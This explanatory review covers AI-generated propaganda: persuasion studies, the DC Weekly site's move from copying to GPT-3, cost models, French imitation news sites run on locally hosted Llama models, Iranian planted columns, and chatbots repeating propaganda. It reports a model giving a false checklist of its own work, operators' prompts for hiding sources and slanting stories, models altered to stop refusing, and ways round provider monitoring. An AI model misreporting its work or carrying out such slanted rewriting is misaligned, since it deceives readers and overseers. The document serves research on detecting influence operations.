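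Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the written messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the size of the gap may depend on the experimental set-up.

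*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. But chatbot users typically received more than 600 words of argument, far more than a speaker could fit into a minute, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the persuasion from the quantity.

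In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points in text conversations, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

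The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against 12 for the restricted ones, and the number of claims closely tracked how persuasive each group was. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing them. This matters for fake news in any format, because a language model can invent supporting details as fast as it can write. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), conversations with chatbots increased people's belief in conspiracy theories they had been unsure about.

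When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study and typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, which is more attention than most visitors give a dubious news site. Murero (2026), in *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, makes a related distinction between what AI can do, what manipulators have used it for and the effects on society that researchers have demonstrated.

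A site or a network of accounts can make up for some of this by repeating the same claim week after week. Dash and colleagues note that repetition increases belief more when it is spread over time, but their participants saw all the posts on each campaign in one sitting.

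## DC Weekly: a propaganda site that switched from copying to GPT-3

DC Weekly was a website that posed as a Washington, D.C. news outlet. It belonged to a Russian-linked influence operation, a coordinated and usually concealed effort to sway public opinion. Its operators first filled it with articles copied from other sites, then in September 2023 began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles instead. Because the site's name and apparent purpose stayed the same, researchers could compare a real campaign before and after the switch, which the persuasion experiments did not allow. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two periods by output, range of topics and effect on readers.

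Two of the researchers had already helped the BBC expose the site in December 2023. In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) connected it to John Mark Dougan, a former police officer who fled the United States for Russia in 2016. The site had shared an internet address with his personal website, and an early registration record gave the owner's name as "Mark Dugan". The site listed 17 journalists, none of whom appear to exist. Two had the same photograph, which showed the author Judy Batalion.

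### Copying with the names replaced

By mid-November 2023, DC Weekly had published over 40,000 stories, almost all of them based on other outlets' work. From late 2021 it copied about 400 stories a week, mainly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site.

The operators disguised the copies with a word-swapping rule. Software apparently replaced "TheGatewayPundit.com" with "DCWeekly.org" wherever it occurred, but other references to the source remained. Promotional articles still mentioned deals with Gateway Pundit, and DC Weekly called that site's founder "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft".

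### How the researchers dated the switch

Before the BBC's report came out, Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site's posts. They analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, they could trace every story to a word-for-word original. From that day on, searches for phrases from the news stories found nothing.

Many of the new stories still matched one that Fox News or another outlet had published the same day, with the same facts, people, quotations and unaltered pictures. One article from the first day ended with a remark that GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. Models can be wrong about their own version, but together with the other changes, the remark is good evidence that the site had started using GPT-3.

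DC Weekly may have used some AI even before it switched to GPT-3. Linvill and Warren found an article from May 2023 that looked like a shortened translation of a Dutch article published the same day, and they thought the operators had used AI to translate it.

### What the leaked remarks revealed

Linvill and Warren estimated that fewer than 1% of the rewritten stories contained a prompt leak. These leaks showed that the operators had told the model not to mention news networks or authors, an instruction that covered "Jim Hoft" and every other name that a replacement rule might miss.

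The operators had also asked for a cynical tone towards the American government, NATO and support for Ukraine, and for a slant favouring Republicans. They apparently sent some of these instructions with every article. Dozens of stories about the war between Israel and Hamas included unrelated cynical comments about big corporations and drug companies. In one, the model added a note that these subjects were not relevant.

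At least once, the model's output included a statement that the article was neutral despite the instructions. In other cases, the model applied its instructions to excess. On the first day of large-scale rewriting, a hurricane report became an attack on Fox's weather coverage for profiting from fear, and a story about a memorial ceremony appeared under the headline "Reflecting on 9/11: Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance".

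Three articles ended with a score of 75 and an explanation of why the story was important. The operators were evidently using AI to both rewrite and rate articles, perhaps to avoid repeating the first day's mistakes. The copied articles had revealed where DC Weekly got its material, and the leaks also showed investigators what its operators wanted readers to think.

### Why output rose

After switching to GPT-3, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before August 2023, when its output fell sharply for unknown reasons. Output stayed low until the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier earlier period as their baseline. A comparison with the weeks just before the switch would have made the increase look much larger.

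It is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to AI. A program can copy a thousand articles almost as easily as a hundred, so the labour of copying can't have held the site back. The operators may have been short of suitable articles. They could publish Gateway Pundit's stories as they were, but a mainstream report needed a new slant and a Russian one needed translating, and a language model could do both.

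The site's operators may also have decided to publish more for other reasons. The site ran the first of a series of planted stories about Ukraine on 31 August, three weeks before the switch, so its role was already changing. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October then gave news sites more to cover. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other changes inside the operation.

The amount of text may also have grown less than the number of articles. The rewritten stories averaged about 200 words. If the copied ones averaged 480, the site was publishing the same number of words a day as before.

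### Topic entropy

To measure the range of subjects, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. They set it to find 28 topics in each period and to estimate how much of each article belonged to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy, which measures how evenly the article is spread over the topics:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

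Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article about a single topic has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, an article spread evenly over all 28 topics has an entropy of 3.33.

The average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues call this "almost twice" the earlier figure, but the new figure is about 1.5 times as high. Both values are low. An article with two topics has an entropy of 0.29 if the smaller topic takes up a twelfth of the text, and 0.45 if it takes up a sixth.

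Average entropy also doesn't directly measure how many subjects a site covers. Suppose one Oakford newspaper writes only about benches, while another has separate articles on benches, burglaries, football and wine. If every article sticks to its subject, both papers have an average entropy of 0. The researchers could have measured the whole site's variety by averaging the topic shares of all the articles before calculating the entropy. Instead, they found that individual articles mixed topics more, for every number of topics they tried from 4 to 48. But an irrelevant paragraph about drug companies could also make an article more mixed.

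A separate test covered particular subjects. A language model scored its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a given statement about each article was true. The table shows the average scores.

| Statement | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The text mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| This is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| This is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

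The war in Israel explains some of this, but the scores for guns and crime were still considerably higher after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators had also changed their sources, from RT and Gateway Pundit to Fox News and various Russian state media, and the new mix of subjects may just reflect what those outlets covered. Wack and colleagues accept that the shift could have been unintentional.

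### Readers' response to the two kinds of article

Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom were included in the final analysis. Each person saw articles from only one period, in the site's original layout. Participants said how much they agreed with an article's main claim, as in Goldstein and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment. They also rated the website's credibility.

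Both kinds of article substantially increased agreement. The copied ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.05. A large difference in credibility is therefore unlikely, at least for these 20 articles. The interval accounts for chance differences between readers but not between articles, so another ten articles from each period might have given a different result.

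People had written all the copied articles, many of them for experienced propaganda outlets. The model started from finished articles that already contained the facts and quotations. The survey is therefore good evidence that a 2023 model could reword such material without making it less convincing, but it did not test whether the model could invent equally convincing stories.

### What a rewritten article cost

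The switch to AI probably made each article slightly more expensive, because copying had cost almost nothing. If the original article, the instructions and the new version came to 1,500 tokens, a rewrite would have cost 9 cents at $0.00006 a token, a mid-2023 price for GPT-4. At about 137 articles a day, 2.4 times the earlier rate of 400 a week, the total would have been roughly $12 a day, and GPT-3.5 was 30 times cheaper.

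For this small sum, the operators got translation, a consistent slant, and text that nobody could trace with a simple search. Hiring people to do the rewriting would have cost about $375 a day, assuming each person rewrote two articles an hour and earned $5.47 an hour, the middle of the range of wages reported for Russian propaganda workers.

These prices and wages come from Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, which estimates how much a propagandist could save by using a language model instead of human writers. Musser's main example is short social media posts. He assumes that a person checks everything the model writes and discards what is unusable. Using the model is cheaper if

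$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + k\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *α* is how many times faster the person can generate and check a post than write one, *k* is the computing cost and *p* is the share of posts that are usable.

Musser put the average cost of a human-written post at $0.44. If checking a model's post is five times as fast as writing one, checking costs about 9 cents per post, and computing adds another cent. Each usable post then costs about 20 cents if half the model's posts are usable, but about 49 cents if only a fifth are, which is more than paying a writer.

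Because the true figures are uncertain, Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of plausible values. On average, the model saved money once about 25% of its posts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). With 75% usable, it cut writing costs by about two thirds, or roughly $3 million for a campaign of 10 million posts. The interval for that saving is very wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

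The wages and workloads come from a few news reports and job advertisements, nearly all about Russian operations, and the estimates of *α* come from studies of programmers. Musser notes that running a network of fake accounts can cost more than producing the text. Similarly, names and delivery were probably the main expense of the broadband industry's fake comments in 2017.

A propagandist has little reason to train a model from scratch. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?* points out that doing so can be extremely expensive. Musser estimated that it would cost less than adapting a free model for $600 only if the propagandist produced more than about 410 million posts.

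Free models also limit what AI companies can achieve by monitoring their users. In one of Musser's examples, 75% of the output from a company's model is usable. If no other model existed, the company would have to catch about 4% of misused outputs to drive a propagandist back to human writers. But if a free model with 70% usable output existed, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Beyond that, the propagandist would switch to the free model. DC Weekly's operators used OpenAI's model anyway. Musser had suggested that propagandists might choose the tool that is easiest to start using, even if another is cheaper.

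### Whether more articles find more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that more supply would increase consumption only if there was unmet demand for misinformation, and they saw no evidence of that. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small group of very active people read most of them, and this group differed from other users in its strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not in its access to false stories.

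They added that most new articles go unnoticed, however cheap they are to produce, because attention is limited. The main obstacle is the cost of reaching people. Better writing would not help much either, because most people get their news from a few well-known outlets and would never see the improved fakes.

AI can also make reliable news more appealing. If people read 20 reliable articles for every misleading one, a 1% increase in reading of reliable news adds as many articles as a 20% increase in reading of misleading news. Simon, Altay and Mercier used estimates of how rare misinformation is to calculate that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news before the added reading of misinformation outweighed the added reading of reliable news. They relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and could not rule out larger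 effects elsewhere.

This argument is about the total amount of misinformation people read, but a propagandist cares mainly about which misinformation they read. Suppose the residents of Oakford read 100 false articles a day from a stock of 10,000. If an operator adds another 10,000 that are just as easy to find, the residents may still read only 100 a day, but about half of those will be the operator's. Extra output could therefore help a government that wants to damage Ukraine, even if people only read it in place of celebrity hoaxes.

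### The planted stories

DC Weekly's most successful stories support the view that distribution matters more than volume. Linvill and Warren identified 12 invented stories, mostly about Ukraine, that the site ran between August and December 2023. The typical one was shared thousands of times, and a few reached millions of people.

One of the stories began with a video posted on 30 September. A woman claimed that she had been an intern at the jeweller Cartier in New York and had served Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, who she claimed had spent $1.1 million there. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso reported the claim, and at least four other African sites followed within hours. One of these, in Nigeria, listed it among its sponsored content. DC Weekly published its version on 3 October, while a suspicious account on X was sending the story to right-leaning influencers.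 Users shared it in English more than 20,000 times on X alone. Within days, an Italian news site had found that the woman lived in St Petersburg.

In late November the site ran a story claiming that President Zelenskyy had secretly bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated the claim. Swann's *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts?* lists earlier fact-checks, including one from 1 December, a week after DC Weekly's article, and one from 19 January.

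The operators spread these stories by choosing themes that certain audiences already wanted to believe and placing the stories where influential people would pick them up. DC Weekly had no social media accounts. Its thousands of rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look like a working news outlet to anyone who followed a link to the yacht story.

Linvill and Warren consider this backdrop the most important use of AI in the campaign. Building a credible outlet used to be slow and expensive. When the Soviet KGB spread the lie in the 1980s that the United States had created the AIDS virus, it started with a letter in an Indian newspaper that the KGB had set up years earlier. AI had made building such an outlet cheap.

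But the evidence for that view is limited. DC Weekly had published a steady flow of stories for nearly two years by copying, and survey participants found the site about as credible with copied articles as with rewritten ones. They judged it from individual articles, so they had little chance to notice that the rest of the site was copied. The rewriting may have helped more by making the site harder to expose. Linvill and Warren also admit that nobody can measure with confidence how much DC Weekly contributed to each story's spread. Its operators seem to have been satisfied, since they created similar sites soon after the BBC's report.

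### The argument since 2025

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections. They also answered the objection that repetition might lead people to believe false claims. One study they cite exposed over 1.7 million voters to an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found very little effect. Another found that repeating Donald Trump's false statements increased belief in them among Republicans but reduced it among Democrats.

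Simon and Altay conceded that AI text might have more influence on subjects where little else is available. They also assumed that cheaper high-quality content would help deceivers more than reliable publishers, who risk their reputations when they use AI carelessly. This weakens the earlier argument that AI would improve both sides. But they still thought AI could do little to make a source seem more trustworthy, which is what Linvill and Warren believed DC Weekly's operators had used it for.

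Some evidence from social media suggests that AI can help unknown sources find an audience. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X that users had corrected through Community Notes. About 7% contained AI-generated material. The posts with AI-generated material tended to come from smaller accounts and were rated less believable, but they were more likely to go viral than the others.

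This finding is weak evidence about written news. About 87% of the AI posts contained pictures or video, and the researchers identified AI material only when a user's note mentioned it, which users are less likely to do with text. A post from a small account may also have to go viral before anyone writes a note about it, so less successful posts from small accounts would be missing from the data.

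*Industrialized Deception* cites an analysis by Sandrini and Somogyi, which found that early generative AI harmed news consumption by leading people towards deceptive content, and that benefits came only after the technology had developed further.

The French sites with AI-generated news are more direct evidence against the idea that people have to seek out dubious sites, since they reached nearly 40% of the population in one month, mostly through Google. Much of what these visitors read may have been accurate, but many of them probably followed a recommendation rather than looking for misinformation. When software chooses what people see, publishing thousands of articles gives an operator many more chances to be recommended.

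## AI-written propaganda in 2025 and 2026: imitation French news sites and planted columns

Some French sites publish AI-written articles to gain political influence rather than advertising money. In 2025, VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, described a pro-Russian influence operation known as Storm-1516. The operation spreads invented or slanted stories largely through CopyCop, a network of websites that look like news outlets. Some of these sites posed as real French outlets, including Le Monde, Le Parisien and Ouest-France.

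Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles published on 84 of these sites between December 2024 and December 2025. For comparison, they chose 2,385 mainstream articles on similar subjects, written by human journalists in the same period. The Ouest-France press group supplied these from 12 sources. The propaganda collection is incomplete because sites were going offline while the researchers were gathering it. All 84 have since shut down.

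### How the articles differed from ordinary news

| Measure | Imitation sites | Mainstream press |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation score | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another article | about 10% | 2.5% |

The quotation score is the share of an article's sentences that contain a quotation. The median article had 14 sentences on the imitation sites and 18 in the mainstream press, so a typical propaganda article had one or two sentences with quotations and a typical news story had about six. The program looked only for quotation marks, so it could also count scare quotes, as in "so-called 'leaders'". If propagandists use them more than reporters do, the real gap is wider than these scores suggest.

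The objectivity score compares two counts of words and phrases:

$$\text{objectivity} = \frac{O}{O + S}$$

*O* is the number of names, dates, figures and similar factual expressions, plus some vague but neutral terms such as approximations. *S* is the number of evaluative terms and first-person words such as "we" and "our". The sentence "Oakford's reckless mayor spent $2,000 on our ugly benches" has two factual items (Oakford and $2,000) and three subjective ones (reckless, our and ugly), so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. The score measures style, not accuracy, so it would still be 0.4 if the mayor had really spent $20.

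The imitation sites scored lower on objectivity in 19 of the 20 subjects the researchers compared, so a preference for subjects that invite opinion does not explain the gap. But the two collections differ in who wrote them, why, and for which outlets, and any of these differences could explain it. Poor sourcing, for example, may be common in propaganda generally. Some of the same researchers had earlier examined 100 articles from a set of propaganda that VIGINUM identified in 2023, and found adequate sources in 35% of them, compared with 80% of mainstream articles.

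The articles were also more negative than ordinary news, and they became more negative towards the end according to one of the three language programs used to test this. For example, an article about thefts of expensive bicycles blamed President Macron's government for ignoring the thefts and so making a critical economic situation worse.

### Leaks on 50 of the 84 sites

Icard and colleagues had a language model read every article and look for traces of the prompt. It found some on 50 of the 84 sites, in three forms:

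- In 115 articles, the model that wrote the text had commented on its task, for instance by noting that the original story did not mention Macron.
- In 81, it claimed an identity, usually that of an expert with more than 30 years of experience. Most of these were on one site.
- In 42, it had left English in the French text.

Each article has only one label, so these add up to 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. Linvill and Warren estimated under 1% for DC Weekly, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the French study used a broader definition and nobody checked its automatic labels against human judgement. One of the French study's examples of leaked English is an invitation to subscribe and get the latest posts by email. Many WordPress blogs use that wording as standard, so it may have come from the web page rather than the model.

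The 34 sites without a detected leak may have worked the same way. About 6% of articles had a leak, leaving out the expert claims because most came from one site. At that rate, a site with the median number of articles, 25, would have roughly a one in five chance of showing none.

The most informative leak was a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of Jeffrey Epstein, in which the model reported on each of its ten instructions. It had to isolate the source article and rewrite it in French in different words, keeping the substance and the people but removing every mention of other media. It had to condemn Macron's government, President Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leadership, and present Vladimir Putin favourably. If the source mentioned France's economic problems, the model had to focus on them. It also had to avoid writing about anyone the source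 had not mentioned, which conflicts with the instructions to condemn or praise particular leaders when the source does not mention them.

The model's report on its own work is unreliable. The checklist lists a direct condemnation of Macron, with a quoted phrase about firm opposition as proof. The article below it never mentions Macron, and the phrase is about opposition to conspiracy theories. The article does criticise Zelenskyy and describe Putin's view of events as clear-sighted, though the story is about neither of them.

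### The template moves into the prompt

The checklist comes from a single article, but the other comments suggest that the operators used much the same instructions for many stories. A model would not normally point out that a source doesn't mention Macron unless somebody had asked it to write about him.

This arrangement is a new kind of template, in which the instructions are the fixed text and the slot holds an entire article. Suppose an operator in Oakford tells a model to reword every story, hide where it came from and blame Mayor Hart. The stories are about a burst pipe, a football match and a lost dog. The three results may not share a single phrase, but Hart comes out badly in all of them. Unlike the synonym template of 2017, which changed the wording of one message, this template can attach the same message to stories on any number of subjects.

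Readers normally see only the effects of the fixed part. Someone who read only the bicycle story might think a columnist with a grudge wrote it, but comparing it with the Maxwell story and a dozen others could reveal that the same leaders keep appearing in stories unrelated to them. Several of the measurements are also consistent with the instructions. For example, a model that removes every reference to other media is likely to remove some quotations too.

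There was probably more than one template. The experts with 30 years of experience appear mostly on one site, in articles about data breaches and online scandals. The ten instructions include no request for an expert, so that site may have had its own prompt.

A model that samples its words at random rarely writes the same long sentence twice, so the shared sentences need a different explanation. A 14-sentence article that shares over half its sentences with another has at least eight in common with it. The operators may have published one text on several sites with small changes, or given the model the same source twice with very little randomness in its sampling. Icard and colleagues had already removed complete duplicates, and they describe what remained as recycled content.

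An investigator could therefore find about 260 of the articles by searching for a repeated sentence, the oldest method available. Finding the rest requires comparing the articles' statements about Macron, Zelenskyy and Putin.

### Rewriting a text to find its author

DC Weekly used a model from OpenAI, but Insikt Group concluded that the French articles came from models in Meta's Llama 3 family, which the operators ran on their own computers. It thought the most likely models were Llama 3.1 and two versions of Llama 3 altered so that they no longer refuse requests. A company can't monitor how its model is used on someone else's computer, so outsiders have to rely on the published text.

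Icard and colleagues tested Insikt Group's conclusion with a method called RAIDAR. It relies on the idea that a model asked to improve a text will leave alone the wording it would have chosen itself. If Llama wrote the propaganda, Llama should change it less than it changes articles by people. The researchers measured the similarity between a text *t*<sub>1</sub> and its rewritten version *t*<sub>2</sub> as

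$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(t_1, t_2)}{\max(|t_1|, |t_2|)}$$

where |*t*| is the length of a text in characters and lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a model shortens "Oakford paints its benches purple" to "Oakford paints benches purple", it deletes four of 33 characters, counting the space. The similarity is 1 − 4/33, or 0.88.

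Seven models each rewrote all 5,031 articles seven times, following slightly different requests to polish or improve them. Three of the models were Insikt Group's candidates, and nobody suspected the other four.

| Rewriting model | Articles it changed less |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and the two altered versions of Llama 3 | Propaganda |
| Mistral | Propaganda, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr, which is based on Mistral | Propaganda |
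| Qwen | No significant difference |
| Gemma | Mainstream articles |

All three suspected models gave the predicted result, but so did two models included only for comparison, and one of those, Mistral, had the widest margin of all. The operators may have used Mistral as well as Llama, or the two families may write too similarly for the method to tell them apart. The researchers accept that the test does not single out one family.

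Gemma's result counts against the method. The leaks leave little doubt that a machine wrote much of the propaganda, yet Gemma altered it more than it altered the journalists' work. Other features of the two collections, such as their style or the number of quotations, evidently affect how much a model alters a text. The average difference in scores between the collections was also small, explaining about 2% of the variation once other effects were set aside. The method might therefore reveal something about thousands of articles together but very little about any single article.

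A better test would run RAIDAR on French articles from known models and check whether it identified the model that wrote each one. That would take a lot of computing, since the existing test needed an average of 95.5 hours per model on a high-end graphics processor.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

An operator can also place articles in publications that already have readers, which avoids having to attract readers to an imitation newspaper. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes users in Iran who did this under seven invented names, in an operation OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines.

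The operators wrote most of their requests to ChatGPT in Persian and hid their location. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), they gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess it against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions and, once the operators had approved them, wrote a covering email to the editor. It also wrote a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", one of the invented journalists.

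It is safer to call the columns AI-edited than AI-written, as they are often described, because it is unclear who or what wrote the first drafts. The columns' arguments were not necessarily false. Mina points out that a column could make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy and still deceive readers about who was making it.

OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. They appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Washington Post story, gives a figure of at least 20 outlets, but other accounts of the OpenAI report agree with the figure of about a dozen.

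The planted-column operation placed only six or seven articles a month, while the 84 imitation French news sites published at least 220. The people running the column operation put their effort into fitting each column to one editor's requirements.

One planted column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida. Its supposed author was Ervin B. Hoskins, an American freelance writer, and it warned readers about the cost of the war with Iran. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, received it from PeaceVoice, a small liberal organisation in Oregon that had been sending him columns for years. He told the Washington Post that he rarely used them because his area is very conservative, but this one struck him as thought-provoking rather than a harsh attack on President Trump. He did not check who Hoskins was, because he already knew PeaceVoice.

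Darren Linvill, who helped expose DC Weekly, told NPR that AI gave the operators language that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). That is plausible for writers working in a second language. But in Adlerstein's account, the column's moderate tone and the organisation that sent it mattered at least as much, and a competent human editor could have supplied the tone.

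Editors had little reason to suspect the finished columns, since each was written separately for a particular outlet. The better clues were outside the text. Information on some of Hoskins's social media accounts indicated that their activity came from Iran, and OpenAI's online checking tool identified his portrait as made with OpenAI software. The name Michael Harrison had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). OpenAI could see the most, because it could read the operators' requests. It had blocked every account by August, but another article appeared in October. The operators may have already had finished columns, or they may have used another tool.

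### What is known about their reach

Icard and colleagues counted articles, so their study doesn't show how many people saw the French sites. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian imitation of trusted news brands rose by 850% in a year, but that figure measures how often propagandists used the tactic. French sites with AI-generated news have a monthly audience of 23 million, but most of them exist for advertising, so that figure doesn't show how many people saw the propaganda either.

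One outlet that ran the Iranian columns had almost two million Facebook followers. Two of the best-known outlets, Middle East Monitor and the American site Daily Kos, had more than three million followers between them, according to Сизов. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles. Hoskins's pieces on Daily Kos appeared in the community section, where users post without prior staff review. Both outlets have since removed the articles.

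A follower count measures a page's possible audience, and most followers never see most of what the page posts. The Port St. Joe Star, at the small end of the range, serves a county of about 15,000 people. Nobody has reported how many people read any of the columns or whether the columns changed their minds.

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation's material spreads beyond where it started. The articles got a 4, and the batches of comments that the operators posted on social media got a 2. Iran Journal reports that most comments received only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

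The operators' internal reports made the comments look far more successful than they were by counting the views of the posts they had commented on. OpenAI calls this misleading. A comment that nobody read under a popular post would have been credited with all of that post's views. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably a commercial one working for a client, which would explain the flattering figures.

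The gap between the two ratings fits a wider pattern among the 30 covert influence operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told NPR in 2024 that AI did not solve the main problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). That year, an Iranian operation put its AI-generated articles on five websites, some of which Microsoft had already linked to it, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024). A later Chinese operation placed long articles in Latin American media, perhaps partly by paying for them. OpenAI also rated this operation 4, although it could not measure how many people had read the articles.

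The October 2026 report also covers a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI rated the operation 5, higher than any it had disrupted before. The group seems to have used AI little for its public texts. OpenAI mostly saw it use ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, though it also produced some forged documents and scripts for audio recordings.

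Among its successes, the group claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of the local education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles detest. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warns that the group also took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

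Propagandists also still copy other people's work, which gives a site that wants to look scholarly well-written articles for free. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's expert profiles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Some of the copies carried the wrong author's name.

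### Propaganda that reaches chatbots

A propaganda site can also influence people who never visit it if a chatbot finds its articles while searching the web for an answer. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that researchers had found this happening in July.

The risk is greatest with a data void, a subject that reliable outlets hardly cover. If no newspaper has written about Oakford's benches, the false article may be all the chatbot finds, whereas coverage in ten newspapers would give it other sources. Reworded copies on several sites could make matters worse by looking like independent confirmation.

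The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation, tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI asked about subjects that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
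|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, questioned or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all these answers that presented the claim as true, about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. The remaining repetitions are less troubling. For example, a chatbot that repeats a claim but attributes it to Russia's defence ministry and says it found no independent confirmation gives the reader good reason to doubt it.

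The researchers also asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, and the wording of the answer changed every time. Some answers presented the capture as a fact, others attributed it to the Russian ministry with or without a warning, and at least one reported no evidence for it.

The researchers chose these questions because reliable coverage was missing, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general. The study is not specifically about the CopyCop sites, and some of the claims came directly from state media such as TASS and Sputnik. It also gives stronger evidence that chatbots have this weakness than that anyone planned to exploit it. GDI believes some sites exist to fill such gaps, but a site that publishes thousands of articles on obscure subjects would end up in chatbots' answers even if its owner hadn't intended it.

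GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. In 34 matched pairs of answers, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the block and one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, perhaps because other pages carried the same story. The blocklist would also need constant updating, because a network like CopyCop can replace a closed site with a new address.
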